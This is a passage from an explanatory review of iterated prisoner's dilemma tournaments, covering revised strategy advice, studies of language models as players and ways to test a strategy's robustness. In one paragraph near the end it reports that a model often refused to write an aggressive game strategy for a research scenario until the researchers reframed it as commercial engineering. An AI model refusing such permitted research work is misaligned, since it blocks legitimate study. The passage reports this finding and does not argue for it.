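| Axelrod's 63 programs | Tit for Tat | 92% | 75% |
| The same, with Stewart and Plotkin's strategies | ZD-GTFT-2 | 93% | 73% |
| Library strategies only | EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 | 74% | 62% |
| Library and Axelrod's programs | EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 | 76% | 63% |
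| Axelrod's 63 programs, 1% noise | M. Batell | 61% | 65% |

In the four tournaments without noise, the winner cooperated about a fifth to a quarter more often than the average. In the 272-strategy tournament, all of the top 16 strategies cooperated more often than the average. These results suggest that the winner's cooperation rate matches the average only loosely, at least in large pools, but the pools overlap and are too few to overturn a pattern from thousands of tournaments. In small pools, the winner's own moves make up a good part of the average, which pushes the ratio of the winner's rate to the average towards 1.

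Even if the winners cooperated at close to the average rate, we could not conclude that matching the average helps without comparing them with the losers, many of which may have matched it too. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that matching could explain Tit for Tat's early success, because a strategy that copies its opponents ends up cooperating at near the average rate. But Tit for Tat does this in every pool of entrants, and it missed the top fifteen here.

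### Five revised recommendations

From these results the study draws five pieces of advice to replace Axelrod's four.

| Recommendation | Main number behind it |
|---|---|
| Be nice when there is no noise or matches are long | correlation of −0.50 between rank and cooperating after mutual cooperation, in standard tournaments |
| Be provocable in short matches and generous in noise | coefficient for forgiveness of 0.41 with random endings and 0.06 with noise |
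| Be a little envious | correlation of 0.46 to 0.59 between rank and distance from zero-determinant behaviour |
| Be clever | 10 of the top 15 in standard tournaments are trained programs |
| Adapt to the environment | winners' cooperation rate close to the pool's mean |

A designer can act on the advice about niceness, which also agrees with nearly every noise-free tournament since 1980. But the number behind it is the rate of cooperation after mutual cooperation, which is slightly different from niceness because it counts provoked and unprovoked defections alike. The trained programs generally don't defect first, but one of them, EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2, can defect after mutual cooperation if its opponent defected earlier in the match. It won one of the paper's example tournaments although it cooperated after only 84% of rounds of mutual cooperation.

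The advice to be provocable in short matches has good support, and theory agrees, since a short match leaves little time to benefit from forgiving. These data give weaker support for generosity in noise. Even in noisy tournaments, more forgiving strategies ranked lower on average, though the penalty was smaller. The evidence for generosity comes from the winners of noisy tournaments, whose rate of forgiveness tended towards one half. Unlike the winners of standard tournaments, they included no group that never forgave. The best rate may well be intermediate, which a linear regression can't detect. Wu and Axelrod's tournament, in which a strategy that forgave 10% of defections beat all 63 of the original programs, is more direct evidence for generosity.

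The advice to "be a little envious" is harder to turn into a program. Tit for Tat lies at the edge of the extortionate family, so a strategy can be close to that family without exploiting anyone. The example tournament gives better evidence of exploitation. Its winner defected while its opponent cooperated in 19% of rounds, and the reverse happened in 7%. But the winner was trained to score points, not to maximize its margin over opponents. It outscored weak opponents because exploiting them earned points. A designer who tried to be envious of everyone would end up with something closer to Always Defect or EXTORT-2.

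The trait analysis barely supports the idea that cleverness helps a strategy do well. The share of a match that a strategy remembers had a correlation of only −0.10 with rank in standard tournaments and −0.08 in noisy ones. PSO Gambler Mem1, which remembers a single round, came tenth in standard tournaments with a median of 0.05. The success of the trained programs contradicts Axelrod's warning by showing that complexity is no handicap. It is weaker evidence that complexity made them good, because they were also tuned to this library.

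Adapting to the average is the least usable of the five. An entrant doesn't know the pool's cooperation rate in advance, and a program has information only about its current opponent. Matching the pool's rate also wouldn't help by itself. A program that cooperated at random in 63% of rounds would match the mean of the 272-strategy pool but give its opponents no reason to cooperate.

### Many tournaments, one set of strategies

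The number of tournaments makes the study look broader than it is. All the pools come from the same 195 strategies, which can form only 18,915 different pairs, and any two strategies appear together in about a third of the trials. More trials reduce the effect of chance and vary the settings, but they add no new opponents. The regressions' tiny p-values need the same caution. The standard tournaments contain about 1.1 million individual results, but a strategy that forgives often and ranks low contributes thousands of results that all repeat the same fact.

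As in the 2017 tournaments, the trained programs had an advantage because Harper and colleagues had trained them against most of the same opponents. This includes the best generalist, Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05. Its results show that it can handle new combinations of mostly familiar opponents under new rules, which is easier than handling unfamiliar opponents. Its seventh place among the 272 strategies is somewhat better evidence that it can handle unfamiliar ones, since many of Axelrod's original programs were new to it.

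Similar strategies can also fill several places in a ranking. In tournaments with random endings, seven of the top fifteen places went to variants of one design, Nice Meta Winner, which consults a team of other strategies from the library before each move. Because these variants are so similar, their success is evidence about that one design and should count as closer to one result than to seven.

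The evidence is most limited for tournaments that combine noise and random endings. Only 117 tournaments had low values of both, and a given strategy entered about half of them, so each median rests on roughly 59 results. Raider's median of 0.022 puts it less than two places ahead of MEM2, at 0.037, in a pool of 100. The generalist also did worst in this type of tournament.

Finally, every tournament used the same payoffs, although Kretz found that payoffs can change the winner. The success of Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 has therefore been shown only for the payoffs on which it was trained. Its table of states is fixed, so a larger temptation or a harsher penalty for being exploited would change its score but not its rules.

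## Language models as tournament players

Unlike a fixed program, a language model can adjust its play to the payoffs given in its prompt. But it can also react to details that should make no difference, such as the format of its instructions.

A language model can enter a tournament either by choosing each move from a prompt that contains the rules and the match history, or by writing a strategy in advance, which researchers turn into an ordinary program. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues) uses the first method with GPT-4 and other models. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses the second because earlier research had found that models choosing single moves missed simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their moves. Researchers can also inspect a written strategy before it plays.

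### Strategies written in advance

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated Willis and colleagues' experiment with four newer models. It has four steps:

1. The model writes 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies.
2. A language model converts them into code.
3. The 75 programs play a round robin of 2,775 matches, 20 times over. Matches last 1,000 rounds with the usual payoffs, either without noise or with 10% of moves reversed.
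4. Twelve players, each with one of the three attitudes, go through a Moran process until only one attitude is left. For each match, a player draws a random program with its attitude.

The model gets one of three prompts. The direct prompt describes the game in game theory terms. The disguised prompt describes a situation such as a trade negotiation, and the model then adapts its plan to the game. The third has the model criticise and rewrite its first answer.

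The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over in 500 runs. Each cell gives the results for the direct, disguised and rewriting prompts, in that order. If attitude made no difference, the figures would be about 33% when four of the twelve players start aggressive and 67% when eight do.

| Model | 4 aggressive, no noise | 4 aggressive, noise | 8 aggressive, no noise | 8 aggressive, noise |
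|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 / 5 / 23% | 24 / 28 / 29% | 12 / 32 / 59% | 60 / 64 / 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 / 24 / 21% | 20 / 40 / 36% | 24 / 65 / 56% | 61 / 77 / 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 / 19 / 27% | 31 / 36 / 32% | 36 / 60 / 62% | 63 / 70 / 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 / 12 / 4% | 14 / 31 / 25% | 22 / 46 / 28% | 52 / 66 / 60% |

Without noise, aggression always did worse than chance. GPT-5.4 Mini's programs show why. With the direct prompt, its aggressive programs averaged 1.02 points per round against one another and 1.08 against cooperative ones. Its cooperative programs averaged 1.07 against aggressive ones but 3.00 against one another.

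Noise helped aggressive players in every row and with every prompt. The prompt also changed how the models ranked. With eight aggressive players and no noise, Claude's aggressive programs took over least often of any model's under the direct prompt, 12% of the time compared with 22% for GPT-5.4 Mini's. After rewriting, the figures were 59% for Claude and 28% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

Zúñiga Bolívar puts more weight on the finding that, when the three attitudes started equal and there was no noise, the cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. That count is fragile because the neutral programs usually cooperated almost as much as the cooperative ones. By a rough calculation, only three of the 12 combinations gave the cooperative attitude a larger lead over the neutral one than chance could easily explain.

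The number of combinations in which cooperation wins most often also depends on which model turns the strategies into code. In the May study, each company's own model converted its strategies, so differences between models could partly reflect coding ability. In August, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) removed this problem in *Not a Monolith* by using GPT-5.4 Mini to convert the strategies of four Chinese models. Zúñiga Bolívar attributes the problem to the 2025 experiment too, but Willis and colleagues used GPT-4o to convert all their strategies. Cooperation was the most frequent winner in 6 of 12 combinations with GPT-5.4 Mini, and in 9 of 12 with a different converter. With the direct prompt, equal starting numbers and no noise, aggression took over in from 1% of runs for Qwen3-Max to 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

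Willis and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and got similar results from both. From an equal start, aggressive strategies took over in 4% to 19% of runs without noise and 15% to 37% with noise. The researchers also entered each attitude in a pool of 11 human-written strategies and repeated that tournament 200 times. The cooperative and neutral entries did well and the aggressive ones did poorly, though GPT-4o's aggressive strategies improved markedly after rewriting.

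That check was important because, in the evolutionary runs, each model's programs played only against programs written by the same model. Those runs compare attitudes but cannot show which model would win a tournament against the others. The population's size and rules may also affect the results. Zúñiga Bolívar notes an apparent conflict with *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which found that newer models led to worse collective outcomes in much larger populations that evolved differently.

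### A tournament between five models' rules

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, put different models' strategies in one pool. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round, and 50 times after each possible outcome of the previous round. The answers define a memory-one strategy for each model, which can play any opponent without further prompts. The prompt called the two moves L and R and did not name the game.

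All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes defected in the first round. They differed in how they responded to defection:

- Claude Sonnet 4 defected only after it had cooperated and the other player had defected, a strategy called Forgiver.
- GPT-4o played Grim.
- Llama 3.3 70B forgave about a quarter of defections.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro played a variant of Win-Stay, Lose-Shift.
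- GPT-5 fell between Win-Stay, Lose-Shift and Forgiver.

Pal and colleagues then ran tournaments under 15 settings, which varied the ending probability, the payoffs and, in one case, the prompt. Claude's strategy won 12 of them when strategies also played copies of themselves and 11 when they did not. GPT-5's won one with self-play and two without, and Gemini's and Llama's won one each in both formats.

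Under the original setting, four of the five strategies always cooperated with one another, so their order depended entirely on their matches with Gemini. Gemini opened with defection in 9 of 50 trials. A calculation from the reported probabilities shows that, in matches averaging 100 rounds, this opening lowers Forgiver's score by about 12 points compared with steady cooperation, and Grim's by more than 80.

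A pool with more defectors would suit Forgiver less, because it averages only half a point per round against Always Defect, like Win-Stay, Lose-Shift.

Some models did not respond to changes in the game that should have affected their play. Claude kept playing Forgiver even when the prompt gave an ending probability of 50%, while Gemini and GPT-5 cooperated less as that probability rose. When Pal and colleagues made defection more profitable, GPT-5 moved from Forgiver towards Always Defect, but Claude kept the same strategy in every version that was still a prisoner's dilemma.

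### Models that choose every move

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the largest study of move-by-move play, covering 25 models from seven developers. The models played the prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds, and the prompt gave the number of rounds and used neutral letters for the moves. The figures below appear to combine results from several versions of the prisoner's dilemma and from related games, such as contributing to a public good.

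| Model | Cooperation rate | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected | In round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | below 2.7% |

Affonso takes Claude's cooperation in the last round as a sign that it may value cooperation for its own sake. But Claude may simply have kept responding to opponents as it had earlier in the match, which would produce its 56.9% cooperation rate if about 59% of them had cooperated in round 9. Either way, it did not exploit the known ending as Gemini did. In Pal and colleagues' ten-round games, only GPT-5 defected in the last round when the prompt had announced it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated throughout. Knowing the match length therefore affected the Gemini model Affonso tested but not the previous generation, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

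Cooperation rates also varied widely between other versions, so one model's result is a poor guide to its successor's. GPT-4o Mini cooperated in 50.3% of moves and GPT-5 Mini in 6.3%, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated in 48.4%. Among Google's models, the rate rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

In this study, nine frontier models played only fixed strategies, once per combination, while the other 16 models also played one another. Any difference between the large and small models may therefore be partly due to their opponents. Affonso reports cooperation rates, not a ranking by points, so the study does not show which model plays best.

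### Changing the ending probability

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in evolutionary tournaments alongside classic strategies. The models they tested are now several generations old, but the study gives the most direct evidence on how the ending probability affects which player wins when models choose their own moves.

Six of the seven tournaments began with two copies each of ten classic strategies, a Gemini model and an OpenAI model. The 24 players played 276 matches in each of five phases. After each phase, strategies gained or lost copies according to their points per move. Matches used the usual payoffs and lasted at most 30 rounds. The seventh tournament had four copies each of three companies' models, Random and a program called Bayesian. Bayesian works out which of four simple strategies its opponent is most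 likely to be using and plays the best reply.

| Models | Ending probability | Gemini's cooperation | OpenAI's cooperation | Most copies by phase 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | 63.1% | 80.9% | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift (6) |
| The same | 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% | Tit for Tat (3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o Mini | 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | Bayesian (7) |
| The same | 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | no change |
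| The same | 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | Gemini (16) |
| The same, with Random added back each phase | 10% | 84.4% | 87.3% | Bayesian and Generous Tit for Tat (4 each) |
| The same plus Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 92.5% | 95.7% | Bayesian and Gemini (6 each) |

Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating when the ending probability rose to 75%, and its copies grew to more than two thirds of the population. GPT-4o Mini cooperated even more than before and died out by the third phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros see this as evidence that Gemini reasoned strategically, and its change of play was certainly right. But winning required little skill, because matches lasted only 1.3 rounds on average and the ending probability was close to the 80% at which Always Defect becomes dominant. The organisers had left Always Defect out of the pool, so Gemini was the only entrant that played almost exactly like it.

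The lack of change at 25% is also less remarkable than it looks, because the software rounded populations to whole copies. A strategy with two copies gained a third only if it scored about 12% above the average, and lost one only if it scored about 13% below, so fairly large differences in score could leave the population unchanged. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so luck may also account for some of the smaller changes in the table.

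*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) reports that language models did at least as well as the best of 240 classical strategies, but its numbers are hard to trust. In one comparison, a model reportedly cooperated in 81.4% of moves and averaged 4.25 points per round. Under the stated payoffs, a player that cooperates that often can average at most 3.37.

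### Small changes in the prompt

Rewording a tournament's announcement can change how a language model plays, though it leaves a program's code unchanged. When Pal and colleagues added "Try to get more points than the other agent" to their prompt, four of the five models always defected and Llama played Grim. When they added "Be a saint" instead, four of the five always cooperated.

More surprisingly, the instruction "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost always. It only restated the aim of a tournament, and the original prompt had already told the models that their reward was their total number of points. Their earlier strategies cooperated with each other, but the new ones would earn only about 1 point per round against each other.

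Even the format of a persona, the prompt's description of the character a model should play, can change how often the model cooperates. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in ten-round matches, with 30 runs per condition. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, it cooperated in 98.2% of moves with a plain version of a persona and 23.0% with a more descriptive version of the same persona. For the other three models, the largest differences in cooperation between formats were 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek V3.2.

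The effect of the format depended on the opponent. Switching from the plain to the descriptive version changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four fixed strategies and by 75 points against its own copy. Two copies react to each other, so an early defection by one can lead both to defect. The effect was also larger in self-play for Claude and Gemini, but slightly smaller for DeepSeek.

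Presenting the game in terms of morality or risk had less effect than the persona for three of the models. The largest difference between presentations was 19.3 points for GPT-5.2 and 3.3 for Claude. For DeepSeek it was 8.8, about the same as the effect of the persona.

The scale of the payoffs may also affect how models play, though it doesn't change how fixed programs rank. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested five models in five languages at ten payoff scales and found that the scale affects how much the models cooperate.

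### Recognising the game

Language models learn from text that includes decades of writing about Tit for Tat, so a model may have already read about a good strategy. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that random endings and unfamiliar opponents make memorised answers of little use. Their argument is not very convincing, because their prompt gave the usual payoffs and the probability of the game ending, and published work explains how to play when the end is near.

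Pal and colleagues' neutral labels are a better precaution, but their first experiment kept the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which a model could recognise. The answers closely matched several named strategies. A model could have recalled these or worked them out from the incentives, and neither study shows which.

Some prompts disguise the game as another situation, such as a trade negotiation, to test whether the description matters. Willis and colleagues observed that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still wrote strategies based on game theory when given such a prompt. In the May 2026 study, however, aggression took over more often with the disguised prompt than with the direct one for all four models, regardless of the noise level and starting numbers.

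With the direct prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive and cooperative programs both averaged 1.24 points per round against each other. With the disguised prompt, the aggressive programs averaged 1.80 and the cooperative ones 0.99. The cooperative strategies written for a negotiation were apparently easier to exploit. Unlike the direct prompt, the disguised one also required adapting the plan to the game, which may have contributed.

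The disguised prompt helped in one case. With 10% noise, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative programs averaged 2.51 points per round against one another under the disguised prompt, compared with 2.07 under the direct one. Willis and colleagues suggest that the model handled possible accidents better when it considered a realistic situation.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for an early scenario in which academic researchers could share their findings with a colleague or hide them. The refusals stopped when Willis and colleagues changed the setting to commercial engineering.

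## How to test whether a strategy is robust

A designer has to choose a program before knowing who else will enter, how long matches will last or how often errors will reverse moves. Calling a strategy robust means predicting that it will do well anyway. The evidence for that prediction always comes from tests with particular opponents, rules and measures of success.

### Four measures and their assumptions

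| Measure | How to calculate it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | mean over all matches against a stated pool | future opponents will come in the same proportions |
| Worst score | lowest score against any opponent in the pool | the least favourable opponent matters more than all the others |
| Largest regret | biggest shortfall from the best available score against the same opponent | the designer most wants to avoid missing a large gain |
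| Share of settings near the top | fraction of tournaments in which the strategy places in, say, the top 5% | the settings tried resemble future ones, and only rank matters |

Judging a strategy by its worst score suits games in which the opponent wants to do as much damage as possible. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, this measure favours defection, because Always Defect gets at least 1 point per round, or 200 points in a 200-round match. No program can guarantee more, because it can't get more than 1 point per round if its opponent always defects.

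Regret avoids this problem by comparing a program's score with the best score possible against the same opponent. A program that scores 200 against Always Defect has no regret, because no program can score higher. One that scores 204 against Grim has a regret of 398, because the best reply earns 602. But the designer still has to limit the list of opponents. If the list includes the automata that cooperate only after a password of eight moves, every deterministic program has a largest regret of at least 760 points, so the measure hardly separates good programs from bad ones.

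Ranking strategies by average regret gives the same order as ranking them by average score, because every entrant has the same benchmark against a given opponent.

### Four winners from one table of scores

The score table from Axelrod's first tournament, reprinted by Rapoport and colleagues, has enough data to try out these measures. Regret here is how far a program's score fell below the best score any entrant achieved against the same opponent. The last column shows how many of the fifteen opponents a program had the best score against, including ties.

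| Program | Total score | Worst score | Largest regret | Best or joint-best scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | **7,568** | 225 | 315 | 6 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 7,507 | 213 | 327 | 7 |
| Shubik | 7,211 | **265** | 433 | 5 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 7,166 | 200 | 504 | **8** |
| Friedman (Grim) | 7,102 | 207 | 497 | 6 |
| Graaskamp | 6,012 | 238 | **302** | 0 |

A different program wins on each of the four measures. Graaskamp's program came ninth on points and never had the best score against any opponent, but its largest regret was smaller than any other program's. Tit for Tat comes first, fifth, second and joint third on the four measures, and no other program does as well across all of them.

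The lower maximum regret of Graaskamp's program is weak evidence that it was safer than Tit for Tat. Both programs have their largest regret against Joss's program, so the comparison depends only on their scores against that opponent, which were 238 for Graaskamp's program and 225 for Tit for Tat. The benchmark of 540, which Downing's program set, is realistic because Joss's program cooperates 90% of the time with a steady cooperator, so cooperating throughout would earn about 540 points.

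The entry of a third program can also change how two others rank. If Downing had not entered, the best score against Joss's program would have been 416. Nydegger's program would then have had the lowest maximum regret, at 164, ahead of Tit for Tat at 191. Graaskamp's would have dropped from first to ninth, at 298.

The count of best scores is also sensitive to small margins. Stein and Rapoport's program leads partly because its late defections gained a point or two in a few matches. If any score within ten points of the best counts as a best score, Grim leads with ten opponents, ahead of Tit for Tat, Davis's program, and Stein and Rapoport's program with nine each.

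A designer can measure the share of settings a strategy wins by varying the pool of programs. Removing two of Tit for Tat's fourteen rivals at a time gives 91 pools, and Tit for Tat wins 68 of them. But each pool still contains thirteen of the original fifteen programs, so the 91 results provide much less evidence than 91 separate tournaments would.

### Copies in the pool

An average score gives a strategy more influence each time someone enters another copy of it. If each program's match against Random counts twice, as if a second copy had entered, Tideman and Chieruzzi's program outscores Tit for Tat by 8,080 points to 8,009. A second copy of the anonymous entry, which also played more or less at random, would also put their program ahead, and seventeen extra copies of Random would make Grim the winner.

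A strategy's worst score and largest regret don't change when an opponent appears twice, because neither depends on how common each opponent is. For the same reason, a single pairing can determine either measure.

Near-copies are harder to handle. The eight nice programs behave almost identically with one another and make up more than half of the pool. In the next table, they count as a single opponent, and each program's score against that opponent is its average score against the eight.

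| Program | Average, fifteen opponents | Average, nice programs counted as one |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 505 | 422 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500 | 414 |
| Graaskamp | 401 | 423 |
| Downing | 391 | **427** |

Counting the eight nice programs as one opponent moves Downing's program from tenth place to first. This doesn't show that it was the best program, because the nice programs are alike only with partners that cooperate. Their scores against Downing's program range from 158 to 601, so it makes sense to count them as one opponent for a program that cooperates with them, but not for Downing's.

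*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) proposes a less abrupt solution, in which similar items share some of their weight. The method needs a distance between items, so for tournament programs somebody would have to choose which matches to measure it in. That choice could matter a lot, because nice programs all cooperate with one another and may differ only in matches against programs that defect.

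### Ratings designed to ignore copies

Nash averaging, which Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, removes the effect of exact copies. In their example, program A beats program B, B beats program C and C beats A, each with a probability of 99%. If the organiser adds a copy of C, B gains another easy opponent and A another difficult one, so an ordinary average ranks B above A.

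Nash averaging instead uses a game in which two players each choose a team, a set of probabilities for picking each program. It rates each program by its average result against a team that no other team can beat on average. If several teams qualify, it uses the one with the most evenly spread probabilities. In the example, this team gives each program a probability of one third. If a copy of C is added, C and its copy each get one sixth. All the programs rate equally with or without the copy.

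The method assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss. To use it on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, an organiser would have to rate strategies by match wins or margins. Always Defect would then share the top rating in any tournament, because it never loses a match. In Axelrod's first tournament, Joss's program would share the top rating, since no opponent outscored it in the reprinted table.

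*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to games in which both sides can gain, so it can be applied to point scores. Imagine a referee who draws a pair of strategies with known probabilities and assigns one to each player. The draw is a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if neither player would gain on average by ignoring the referee and always using one strategy. A strategy's deviation rating is the average change in score from switching to it in this way, so it is never above zero.

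Many draws meet the condition. The method picks the one where the most tempting switch would lower a player's payoff as much as possible, then does the same for the next most tempting switch, until every strategy has a rating.

The next table applies the procedure to the earlier tournament among four strategies, with 200-round matches that include each strategy's own copy.

| Strategy | Average score | Average with a second Always Cooperate | Deviation rating in both cases |
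|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 499.8 | 519.8 | −66.7 |
| Grim | 499.8 | 519.8 | −66.7 |
| Always Cooperate | 450.0 | 480.0 | −132.8 |
| Always Defect | 402.0 | 521.6 | −66.7 |

Adding one more Always Cooperate player to the pool moves Always Defect from last to first on average score but doesn't change the deviation ratings. However, the ratings tie Always Defect with Tit for Tat even in the original pool. They are based on a draw in which the referee pairs Always Defect with Always Cooperate about two thirds of the time, and pairs Tit for Tat or Grim with a copy of itself the rest of the time. No ordinary tournament matches players this way, so the ratings predict tournament winners poorly.

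The ratings still depend on which strategies are entered. If nobody enters Always Cooperate, the other three tie at about −1.0. A strategy that no one has entered has no effect on the ratings, however common it may be later. Balduzzi and colleagues accept that Nash averaging has the same limit, and they describe this limit as "garbage in, garbage out".

In the later paper *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) choose an equilibrium using a measure of spread that accounts for similar strategies as well as identical ones. They also simulated developers who kept adding whichever model would get the highest rating. Under Elo, the rating system used in chess, the models specialised in the skills that the test questions over-represented, while under equilibrium ratings they stayed more varied. A designer who keeps adjusting a program to raise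 its average against one library risks the same kind of specialisation.

Ignoring copies can throw away useful information. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that this kind of rating cannot give important tasks more weight and may judge agents on just a few tasks. In a tournament, the value of copies depends on where they came from. If ten people independently enter Tit for Tat, a designer should expect to meet it often, but if one team enters ten copies of a helper, the number reflects only how many programs the organiser allowed.

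### Opponents the designer has not seen

No rating can make up for testing a program on the opponents used to train or tune it. Before training or tuning begins, the designer needs to set aside whole families of related opponents for the test. If one version of Nice Meta Winner is in the training pool and another is in the test, the test opponent is not really new.

In the 2024 Concordia Contest, entrants developed language-model agents using public scenarios, such as haggling and collective action by workers. The organisers then ranked the agents on scenarios they had held back. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agents had moderate success in negotiation but struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce norms.

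The contest also tested each agent as a resident, where copies of it made up most of the group and met a minority of unfamiliar players, and as a visitor, where it was in the minority. Testing both roles would be useful in the iterated prisoner's dilemma too, since a program like Collective Strategy can be hard to displace as a resident but score badly as a visitor.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired six language models in every combination across four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. It ranked them by average payoff, by payoff after successful models had become more common, and by deviation ratings. Repeating a game encouraged cooperation, but much less when the other players varied. Binding contracts and third parties that chose moves on the players' behalf encouraged it most. These results cover only the six models, and none of the three rankings shows how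 one of them would do against any other model.

*Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) has the same limit. It runs a round-robin tournament of the iterated prisoner's dilemma among language models, with matches that end at random. A model's main score is its average payoff per round against the other entrants, so adding several versions of one model would change every model's results.

When suitable opponents are scarce, researchers can write them by hand or train programs to imitate real players. *ConventionPlay* (2026) uses handwritten partners in a game where two players score by matching each other's choice. One is a stubborn version of Tit for Tat, which repeats a default move until its partner makes a move it knows, then copies that move. Varying these two moves produces many test partners from one rule. However, they all share the same weakness, so success with fifty of them would be little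 better evidence of robustness than success with five.

Programs trained to imitate people can miss rare behaviour. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) trained programs to copy human players in a cooperative card game. The programs reproduced the most common convention but lost some subtler ones, and two copies of the human imitation scored zero in every game they played together. A tournament program could seem robust against such imitations and still lose points to people's less common tactics.

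### Changing length, noise and payoffs together

Testing changes one at a time can miss the effect of combining them. When errors reverse 1% of moves, two Tit for Tat players average 2.94 points per round over ten rounds but only 2.46 over 200, because longer matches give retaliation more time to build up. Separate tests of short matches with errors and long matches without them would both make Tit for Tat look robust.

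The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology study found a generalist by varying the pool, noise and match length together, but it kept the payoffs fixed. Payoffs are easy to vary when the programs don't use them to choose moves, because an organiser can record how often each of the four outcomes occurred in a match and rescore it for any payoffs. Language models, and programs like Downing's that calculate with the payoffs, have to play again when the payoffs change.

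*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms across many two-player games in which each player chooses between two moves. The 2017 preprint counts 144 types of game, most of which are not prisoner's dilemmas. The researchers used six measures, including average score, worst result relative to other algorithms and survival in an evolving population. Matches lasted 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds.

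| Algorithm | Place by average score (100 / 1,000 / 50,000 rounds) | Place by worst result (same lengths) |
|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Bully | 3 / 2 / 1 | 7 / 13 / 20 |
| Fictitious play | 2 / 8 / 14 | 2 / 8 / 16 |
| M-Qubed | 14 / 20 / 4 | 15 / 19 / 5 |
| Generalised Generous Tit for Tat | 11 / 14 / 22 | 11 / 16 / 23 |

S++ came first or second on every measure at every length. It first uses the payoffs to work out a set of possible strategies, some cooperative and some exploitative. It also keeps a target score, which it adjusts towards its recent payoffs. Every few rounds, it chooses among the strategies that could still reach the target. A fixed rule like Generous Tit for Tat does well in prisoner's dilemmas but has no comparable way to adapt to other games.

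One measure is not enough to test whether a strategy is robust. In the longest matches, Bully, which tries to make its partner accept a smaller share, tied for first on average score but came 20th on its worst result. Performance can also vary with match length. Fictitious play, which assumes that its opponent will keep choosing each move as often as before, was among the best in short matches but did less well in longer ones.

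Crandall and colleagues also found that algorithms designed to minimise regret did poorly. These algorithms use a different kind of regret, which compares a player's score with what one fixed move would have earned against the moves the opponent actually made. This comparison doesn't account for how the opponent would have reacted, so in the prisoner's dilemma the best fixed move is always defection.

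The breadth of the test makes it good evidence that S++ can handle different games, but weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar opponents. The 25 algorithms played one another, and at least two others, S and S++/simple, were close relatives of S++, which Crandall had also developed. A separate test with people was less favourable. S++ and its human partners both cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds, though people playing each other did not cooperate consistently either. The rate of mutual cooperation doubled when S++ could exchange simple messages with its partner.

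An evaluator can name the winners in each setting instead of looking for one winner across all of them. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that people compare in pairs, with a separate set of winners for each type of task or user. A tournament organiser could publish a similar list for each noise level and match length. That would help entrants who know the rules in advance, but those who don't would still have to pick one program for all the settings.

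### Judging a claim that a strategy is robust

1. Write down the opponents, match lengths, noise levels, payoffs and measure that the claim covers. If it names none of these, no result could contradict it.
2. Find out which opponents the designer used to build or tune the program. Test it on others, leaving out close relatives of the training opponents.
3. Include simple rivals whose designers had the same chance to tune them. A memory-one program with four well-chosen probabilities is a harder test than plain Tit for Tat.
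4. Remove each opponent in turn, then count each one twice, then group the near-copies. If the program's place changes a lot, name the opponents responsible.
5. Draw the length, noise and payoffs together from stated ranges, and break the results down within those ranges. An overall median can hide a setting in which the program fails.
6. Compare the average score with the largest regret and with the results in the worst tenth of settings. Check whether the designer chose the measure before seeing the scores.
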